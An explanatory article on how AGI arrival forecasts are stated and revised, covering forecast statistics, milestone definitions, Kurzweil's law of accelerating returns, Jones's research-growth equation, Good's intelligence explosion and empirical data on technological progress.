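# AGI timelines drawn from compounding technological progress, and why forecasters revise them

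## What does a forecast of AGI's arrival say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, AI companies and forecasters have tried for decades to estimate when it will arrive, and their estimates range from a year or two away to the next century. Many of the earlier dates rest on the argument that technological progress compounds, because people use existing technology to build new technology. By this reasoning, anyone who expects the next twenty years to bring only as much progress as the last twenty will expect AGI too late. Forecasters often revise their dates, sometimes by decades.

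An AGI forecaster picks a milestone, assigns probabilities to the dates when it might arrive, and often attaches a condition. People in the field call the result a timeline, though newspapers usually reduce it to a single year.

### Mode, median and mean

Suppose that a forecaster in 2026 holds the following beliefs about when AGI will arrive. The numbers are invented.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
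|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2030 | 15% | 40% |
| 2032 | 15% | 55% |
| 2036 | 15% | 70% |
| 2045 | 15% | 85% |
| 2080 | 15% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability first reaches 50%, is 2032. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is about 2040. A forecaster with these beliefs could therefore correctly give any of the three dates, which span about twelve years.

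The mode, median and mean differ because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail. This tail affects the mean most. If the last row read 2180 instead of 2080, the mean would rise to 2055, while the mode and median would not change. If a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive, their forecast has no mean, which is a good reason to quote medians.

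Forecasts can have a long tail of late dates. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, the researcher Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between the last two dates is more than fifty years, compared with five years between the first two.

Confusing the mode with the median has already produced wrong news stories. In April 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Lifland explained on the podcast episode AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team saw 2027 as close to the modal year, and that the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already slipped to 2028 by publication. When the group released a new model that December, the Guardian and other newspapers compared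 the old mode with newer medians and model outputs and reported the difference as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects them, explaining that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The newspapers had also used the date that the model gives when the user sets every input to its median value. That date comes from a single run and can be far from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

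### The milestones

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so a machine that could do every job would count even if nobody had bought it.

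Other respondents in the survey were asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, the 50% dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ, but note that the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think harder about the difficult cases. Wording also affects forecasts of a single milestone. Respondents put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away when they named the year at which it would reach a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

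Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and the site combines them, has two AGI questions, and people regularly mix them up. One now goes by the name "weakly general AI", but Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows it under its original title. It requires a single system that can

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversation;
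- score 90% on a set of commonsense language puzzles;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could do all of this easily. The second question is harder to satisfy. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of it, includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and may send images and audio as well as text. The question also covers robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes this definition as both too strict and too lenient. An AI that could do remote office work might still fail because robotics lags behind, while a system could meet every criterion without being able to run a long project or produce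 a new scientific idea.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, excludes physical work from its definition of AGI but sets a much higher bar for other work. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists also had to forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does.

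The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts a sequence of narrower events:

- Automated Coder (AC): the point at which, in the wording of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): an AI that can also take over the rest of AI research. It must match the company's best researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments.
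- Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, the group asks whether the system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

When the group does plot a date for "AGI", it means TED-AI.

Converting a date for one of these milestones into a date for another requires a separate forecast of the gap between them. The milestones can't even be ranked by difficulty, because the stronger Metaculus question requires robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute excludes, while the Institute requires professional-level work across the whole office economy, which Metaculus does not. At the turn of 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for AC and about January 2035 for TED-AI, so a reader who saw the two dates in separate articles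 might think he had changed his mind. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, defining AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It separately forecasts how long AI would then take to actually do half of those jobs, and gives an even chance that the gap is under ten years.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns that even the same person often uses different definitions of AGI at different times, so an apparent revision may reflect a change in definition.

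### Conditions

The median expert on the Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The heading over this result in the Institute's own post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and omits the condition. If the figures were one person's beliefs, the overall chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Omitting the condition therefore makes the median roughly seven years earlier, though this is approximate because the panel's figures are medians of separate answers.

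Grace and colleagues asked their HLMI question on the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, such as a war. The survey's result was about a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 under that assumption. The PYMNTS headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, omits both the assumption and the probability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, goes further and writes that participants "thought AGI would arrive by 2047".

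Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects a deliberate slowdown would therefore expect AGI later than the group's dates. The group admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point. Its documents implied an allowance for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of any change between an older date and a newer one may therefore come from the change in assumptions.

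### Growth curves and logarithmic scales

Many forecasters reach their dates by extending a trend, and those dates depend heavily on the kind of curve they choose. With linear growth, a quantity increases by the same amount in each period. With exponential growth, it is multiplied by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time stays constant. With superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and reach 2 after a year. In the last column, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

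| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 148 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | no finite value |

After one year the curves are indistinguishable. By year four the superexponential curve is nine times as high as the exponential one, and at year five it reaches infinity, because its doublings take 1 year, then 0.8, then 0.64 and so on, which add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years. Some superexponential curves never reach infinity. If the doublings took 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and the quantity would eventually exceed any exponential but stay finite at every date.

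The AI Futures Project argues that it makes sense to forecast that the length of task an AI can complete, measured in human working time, will become infinite. Such a forecast would be absurd for most quantities, such as the number of computer chips, but if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of any length, this measure has to reach infinity at some finite date. When a reader objected, the group conceded that exponentials are much more common in general but kept its view that this trend is superexponential. Kokotajlo found that replacing the superexponential curve with a plain exponential, with his other inputs fixed, moved his forecast for the arrival of AC five years later, to 2034.

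Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth flattens out, and superexponential growth bends upwards. The doubling time is the time between two points on the straight line divided by the number of doublings between them. A rise from 1 minute to 1,000 minutes is almost exactly ten doublings, so if it took five years, the doubling time is six months. The scale also makes large misses look small. On a chart that runs from 1 to 1,000,000, a result at half the predicted value is only a twentieth of the chart's height below the prediction.

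### What "shorter timelines" can mean

People who say that timelines have become shorter may mean that the expected date has moved earlier, that fewer years remain until it, or that the probability of AGI by some fixed year has risen. These measures can change by different amounts. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, the 50% date for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060, while the remaining wait fell by about seven years, nearly all of it because six years had passed. Hastings-Woodhouse lists changes in both date and wait under one heading: a survey date that moved from 2060 to 2047, and two eminent researchers whose expected wait fell from "many decades" to as little as five years.

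The probability of AGI by a given year can rise while the median stays the same. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. He put 9% on AI progress "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6% on there still being no AGI in 2050, both somewhat higher than the model's figures.

A date can also move later just because time passes. Suppose that, in the invented forecast above, 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The remaining 75% has to scale up to 100%, so each of the five later dates now gets 20%, and the median moves from 2032 to 2036. The probability of AGI by the end of 2032 falls from 55% to 40%. The median was six years away when the forecaster began in 2026, and it is seven years away at the start of 2029.

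## Why would technology that builds on itself speed up?

Kokotajlo's forecast moved by five years when a superexponential curve was replaced with an exponential one, so it matters a good deal which curve a forecaster has reason to expect. The best-known case for a steep curve comes from the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, who argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress speeds up by its nature. He thought forecasters get little warning of this from personal experience, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Economists have a more general equation for the same process, which helps separate what follows from Kurzweil's premises from what he adds to them.

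### Kurzweil's premises

Kurzweil observes that people use the tools they have to make better ones. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him, gives the example of pottery furnaces, which made smelting possible and so led to bronze and steel tools. Kurzweil's own favorite example is the computer. In a talk published by Edge, an online forum for scientists, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, whereas by the time of the talk designers chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. He regards biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process, and concludes that the rate of progress rises exponentially.

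Kurzweil adds that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, and he expects this to make the growth rate itself rise. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil argues that technology can keep growing exponentially because new methods, which he calls "paradigms", take over from old ones. He agrees that growth within any single paradigm, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, runs out of room, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Its progress follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and flattens as the method nears its limit. By his count, chips were the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum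 tubes and separate transistors. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. In the Edge talk he says new paradigms take over because the pressure to develop a successor grows when engineers see a method nearing its end.

A chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only if new paradigms keep arriving on time. If each paradigm improves computing power a thousandfold over 20 years, computing power doubles about every two years for as long as the chain lasts. If each paradigm instead takes twice as long as the one before to deliver the same gain, the doubling time rises from two years to four, then to eight. Pressure to find a successor doesn't guarantee that one exists, so the assumption that successors will keep arriving on time rests on the record of past transitions between paradigms.

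### 20,000 years of progress in a century

Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate, it brings 20 years of progress. The second brings 40, and the tenth brings 10,240:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years

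His claim that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years comes from the same calculation. The first two decades produce 60 years of progress, and five more years at eight times the 2001 rate produce the other 40.

This method applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century brings about 14,800 years of progress, and the first hundred years of progress take 30 calendar years. Changing the doubling time has a much larger effect. If the rate doubled every 20 years, Kurzweil's method would give 1,240 years of progress instead of 20,460.

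The meaning of a "year of progress" is also unclear. Kurzweil bases the ten-year doubling on the time between paradigm shifts, so someone has to decide what counts as a paradigm shift. His rule implies that all the progress in history up to 2001 amounts to about 20 years at the 2001 rate, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20. Yet the published summary of Kurzweil's 2005 talk, *Kurzweil's Law*, equates the next 90 years with "the last 10,000 years". That claim is far weaker, because under the doubling rule a single decade would match all earlier progress.

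### The derivation

In the mathematical part of the essay, Kurzweil turns his premises into a model of computing. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the power of computing, measured in calculations per second for a given cost. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a speed proportional to power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge increases. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge always grows by the same percentage per year. The solution is the exponential W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. If c₁c₂ is 0.07, knowledge grows by about 7% a year and doubles about every ten years.

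Next he adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at a rate c₄, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). The gain in knowledge now depends on the total amount of computation, which is spending multiplied by power per dollar:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

The growth rate of W, the factor multiplying W, now grows exponentially too. If it starts at 7% a year and spending doubles every 20 years, it reaches 14% after 20 years and 28% after 40, and W's doubling time falls from ten years to five and then to two and a half. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. W grows superexponentially but never becomes infinite.

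The formula printed at the end of the 2001 derivation, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), is wrong. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises linearly. The differential equations above come from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and they do give a double exponential. The curve he fits to the historical machines is also a double exponential, and its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000.

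The model also leaves out part of Kurzweil's second premise. He argues that people spend more because computing improves, but in the equations spending grows at a fixed rate regardless. If spending responded to knowledge, even weakly, dW/dt would be proportional to W raised to a power above 1. Kurzweil notes in the appendix that any such power makes knowledge infinite at a finite date. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and prefers the double exponential because it fits the data.

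### The economists' equation

Kurzweil's first result depends on knowledge growing in exact proportion to existing knowledge. Economists who study growth leave that proportion open. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced a version of the research equation that many later writers on AI have adopted:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per year.
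- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling R multiplies the yearly improvement by 2^λ. If λ is 1, progress doubles. If λ is 0.5, it rises by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Doubling A multiplies the yearly improvement by 2^φ.
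- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

*Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes two opposing effects that φ combines. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. But researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each new idea is harder to find, like each new fish caught in a small pond. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is.

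Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(φ−1). With constant research effort, the growth rate falls as A grows if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1. In the table, technology starts at 1 and initially grows at 7% a year.

| φ | Years for first doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 57.1 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 23.7 |
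| 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

When φ is 0, growth is linear, and when φ is 1, it is exponential. When φ is 1.5, the doubling time shrinks so fast that technology would become infinite after 28.6 years. The equation must therefore stop holding before then.

The row for 0.5 is a problem for Kurzweil's argument because technology builds on itself there, yet its growth rate falls. Better technology makes every researcher more productive, so the yearly improvement gets larger. But that improvement grows more slowly than technology itself, so each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. Technology that builds on itself can therefore show anything from steadily slowing growth to explosive growth. If φ is negative, even the yearly improvement shrinks, although researchers still use tools that earlier researchers made.

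Kurzweil's first model is the case where φ is exactly 1. Jones notes that any model of steady exponential growth needs an exact proportionality like this somewhere, because a slightly lower exponent makes growth fade and a slightly higher one makes it explode. He sees little intuition or evidence for φ = 1 in research. He finds the proportionality easier to defend for population, because twice as many people will probably have about twice as many children.

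Kurzweil considers his own assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. For example, a better circuit and a better chip layout each improve a computer by some percentage. This is a fair point about the value of an innovation once someone has found it, but φ also depends on how hard it is to find. Jones describes growth models by two other economists, Kortum and Segerstrom, in which every new idea raises productivity by a percentage but takes more work to find than the last. In these models, producing the same number of ideas each year requires a growing number of researchers.

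### Steady progress can depend on growing effort

When φ is below 1, technology can still grow exponentially if research effort grows too. For the growth rate to stay constant, the rise in R^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(φ−1), which gives:

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) ÷ (1 − φ)

If λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, research effort must grow by 3.5% a year for technology to grow by 7% a year. Each doubling of technology then requires 1.41 times as much effort, so ten doublings, one per decade for a century, require 32 times as much. If φ is 0, they require 1,024 times as much, and if φ is −1, about a million times.

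A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore weak evidence that a technology drives its own progress. The same line could come from φ = 1 with a fixed number of researchers, or from a much lower φ with a growing research workforce. If the workforce stopped growing, the line would stay straight in the first case but bend downwards in the second.

If the number of researchers grows, φ = 1 makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, as in Kurzweil's model with growing spending. Jones argued in his 1995 paper that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this prediction, and he proposed his modified model for that reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also reports measured values of φ well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

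### When technology supplies the research effort

So far people have done the research, and their number has not depended on the technology. Now suppose that the technology does the research itself, and that twice as good a technology amounts to twice as much research effort. Then R = kA for some constant k, and substituting this into the research equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (kA)^λ · A^φ = δk^λ · A^(λ+φ)

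The exponent on A has risen from φ to λ + φ, so growth keeps speeding up when λ + φ is above 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the exponent is 1.5, which moves the same technology from the second row of the table to the last, even though ideas are just as hard to find. If duplicated research lowers λ to 0.3, the exponent is 0.8 and growth still slows over time.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the research equation when λ + φ is above 1.

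Real AI research has more than one feedback loop, and Cunningham and colleagues show how to combine them. The first loop is the direct effect of better algorithms on the search for further algorithms, measured by φ. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search. The strength of this second loop is the product of its two steps. For example, if 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises research output by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Adding this to a φ of 0.4 gives a total of 0.8. If φ is 0.7, the total is 1.1, which is enough for progress to accelerate with no extra people or computing power. These strengths can change over time, so an acceleration may stop when researchers run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

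The condition λ + φ > 1 also treats all research effort as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, noting that it would mean some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. If every task is indispensable and people still have to do a tenth of them, research can become at most ten times faster, however many copies of the AI are running.

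In his model, therefore, two conditions must both hold for a runaway with fixed computing power and a fixed human workforce. The first is the condition above, adjusted for efficiency. λη + φ must exceed 1, where η (eta) is the percentage by which AI research output per unit of computing power rises when technology improves by 1%. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, η has to be above 0.5. The second is that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and the speed required depends on how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. For a middling value of 0.6 on Tadepalli's scale, where 0 means not at all, each doubling of technology has to cut the share of human-only tasks by at least 13%.

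### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that a machine could take over the research is older than these models. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers treats that version as the basic argument on the subject in *The Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would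 be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good describes the case of the research equation where the technology is the researcher. His premises establish that the machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. If a machine of intelligence 1 designs one of 1.5, which designs one of 1.75, then 1.875, and so on, every machine is better than its designer but none ever reaches 2.

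The time each design takes also matters. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each generation is twice as hard to design as the last. If each machine works three times as fast as its predecessor, the next design takes eight months, the one after that just over five, and infinitely many generations fit into three years. If each machine is only one and a half times as fast, the designs take 12 months, then 16, then 21, and progress slows down. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good's "unquestionably", since diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion. Good's argument is a reason to expect much more research effort once machines can do research, but whether that produces an explosion depends on λ and φ.

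### Why acceleration does not give a date

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Good thought in a 1962 essay that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The date was wrong, but that doesn't refute his argument, because the argument didn't imply that date.

Kurzweil got dates by combining his curve for computing with an estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 2001 essay he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and found that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. The date is not very sensitive to the estimate. The 2005 appendix also mentions about 10¹⁹ for a much more detailed simulation, and on his curve the thousandfold increase from 10¹⁶ delays the date by only about nine years. This date is only for hardware, however. Kurzweil wrote that computing capacity is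 necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to come largely from scanning and copying the brain. His well-known date of 2029 for human-level AI therefore depends on a separate forecast about software, which does not follow from the law of accelerating returns.

The research equation gives a finite date when λ + φ is above 1. If technology is growing at a rate g when it takes over the research, it becomes infinite after 1 ÷ [(λ + φ − 1) × g] years. For g = 7%, λ + φ = 1.5 gives 29 years, 1.1 gives 143 years and 1.05 gives 286 years. Even if the runaway is certain, a forecaster can't give a useful date without knowing whether λ + φ is closer to 1.05 or 1.5. These years are also counted from when the technology takes over the research. Under many definitions, an AI that can do this without people is already AGI or close to it, so the forecaster still has to estimate separately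 when that will happen.

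## Does the history of technology show that speeding up?

Under the research equation, technology that builds on itself can speed up, keep a steady pace or slow down, so Kurzweil's claim of acceleration needs data to support it. He drew most of his evidence from computing. Others have tested the trends of dozens of technologies, counted the researchers behind them, and traced world economic growth back thousands of years.

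### Moore's law

In the mid-1970s, Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel observed that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. The doubling time in this pattern, known as Moore's law, stayed close to two years for nearly half a century. The number of transistors therefore grew exponentially, but the growth rate didn't increase.

Kurzweil instead measures computing speed per dollar, starting with the machines of the 1890 US census, and finds that its doubling time has shrunk from three years to one. But a constant Moore's law would explain the one-year figure. If transistor counts double every two years and, as Kurzweil notes, a chip with twice as many transistors also runs twice as fast, then chips become four times as powerful every two years, or twice as powerful every year. The speeding up seems to have come mostly from the switch to chips, which improved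 faster than earlier hardware, so Kurzweil's evidence of acceleration is limited to a few changes of paradigm.

Randy Isaac, a research head at IBM, suggested that Moore's law might be just a set of goals the industry gives itself. Chipmakers did use the law to plan their research and development, according to *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genome data. A shared target would help explain why the pace was so even. But it can't explain the whole trend, because computing was improving exponentially long before anyone made a chip.

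### Dozens of other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that exponential improvement is common, though Bill Gates once described it as rare and said that computing had spoiled people. They gathered 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They then tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting later costs, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

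A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year, did almost as well as the best formula, Wright's law, which dates from 1936 and says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two are hard to tell apart because the production of nearly all these technologies also grew exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. But if production stopped, costs would keep falling under Moore's law and not under Wright's. A forecaster who extends a cost trend usually also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that production will keep growing.

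Typical errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error grew from a factor of two for 2020 to a factor of about five for 2030.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how quickly such errors should grow. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including gasoline, crude oil and nuclear power. The other 53 improved at very different speeds. The halving times below follow from their average rates of decline.

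| Technology | Years of data | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 10 months |
| Hard drives | 20 | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | about 35 years |

Farmer and Lafond assumed that a technology's cost falls at a steady average rate, with a random shock every year, and that the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m yearly changes and forecasts τ (tau) years ahead, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

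τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five yearly changes in the record, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about three times as large (the square root of ten). With sixteen yearly changes, the twenty-year figure falls from 100 to 45. When a trend is extended far beyond a short record, most of the error should therefore come from misjudging the trend.

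In 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. They were larger at every horizon than independent shocks would produce, because good years tended to follow good years. Although the price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year, Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

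These hindcasts also test whether technologies normally accelerate. If they did, forecasts based on recent rates would have been too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this. The hindcasts could miss slow acceleration, because most of the series cover only 10 to 40 years. Computing seems to have accelerated over longer spans. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggest that a constant rate may only be a good approximation for 50 years or less.

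Both groups used whatever records they could find rather than a random sample of technologies. People rarely keep decades of cost data on a product that failed, so exponential improvement is probably less common among all technologies than among these. However, unit costs miss improvements in quality, which were large for products such as televisions.

### The cost of keeping a trend going

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines how much research effort it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. It defines research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers once achieved 35% growth a year and the same growth now takes 18,000, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

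Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and by a similar amount for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the firms that Bloom and colleagues examined.

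Research could get harder within each field while people keep opening up new, easier fields, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole US economy. They measured progress as growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so new fields had not made up for the decline in old ones. A 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited on the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States, with similar results.

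The chip figures give a rough value for φ, the effect of existing technology on further research. Over about 42 years, density doubled 21 times. If twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work (λ = 1), each doubling of density multiplies the effort needed for the next by 2^(1−φ). After 21 doublings, the total increase is 18:

2^(21 × (1−φ)) = 18, so φ ≈ 0.8

A φ of 0.8 means that existing technology helped chip research a great deal, but not enough to sustain exponential growth without more people. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last. If the first doubling took two years, the first five would have taken about 13 years in total, and the sixth would have taken four.

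Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the need for more researchers is unsurprising, since chips had become about 32 million times as dense by its count. It also finds it odd to treat constant exponential growth as the normal outcome. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find". If existing technology had made no difference to research (φ = 0), 21 doublings would have required two million times as much effort, but they took only 18 times as much. However, Kurzweil's model requires φ to be at least 1, and the chip record implies a lower value even on this more favorable reading.

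The estimate of φ for the whole economy is much lower. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, converts Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the United States into a φ of −2.1, so each doubling of productivity takes about 8.6 times as much effort as the last. If machines took over the research, growth would speed up only if λ + φ were above 1. With λ = 1, that sum is 1.8 for chips and −1.1 for the whole economy, so only the chip figure implies that growth would speed up.

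Much of this gap may come from the choice of measure. If a computer's usefulness doubled only once for every five doublings in chip density, the same researchers and chips would give a φ of 0.8 for density but 0 for usefulness. A forecaster who applies φ from chips to AI therefore first has to define what it means for AI to become twice as good.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument about intelligence in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress, an effect they called the "complexity brake." They also pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics, and that past rates of progress need not continue.

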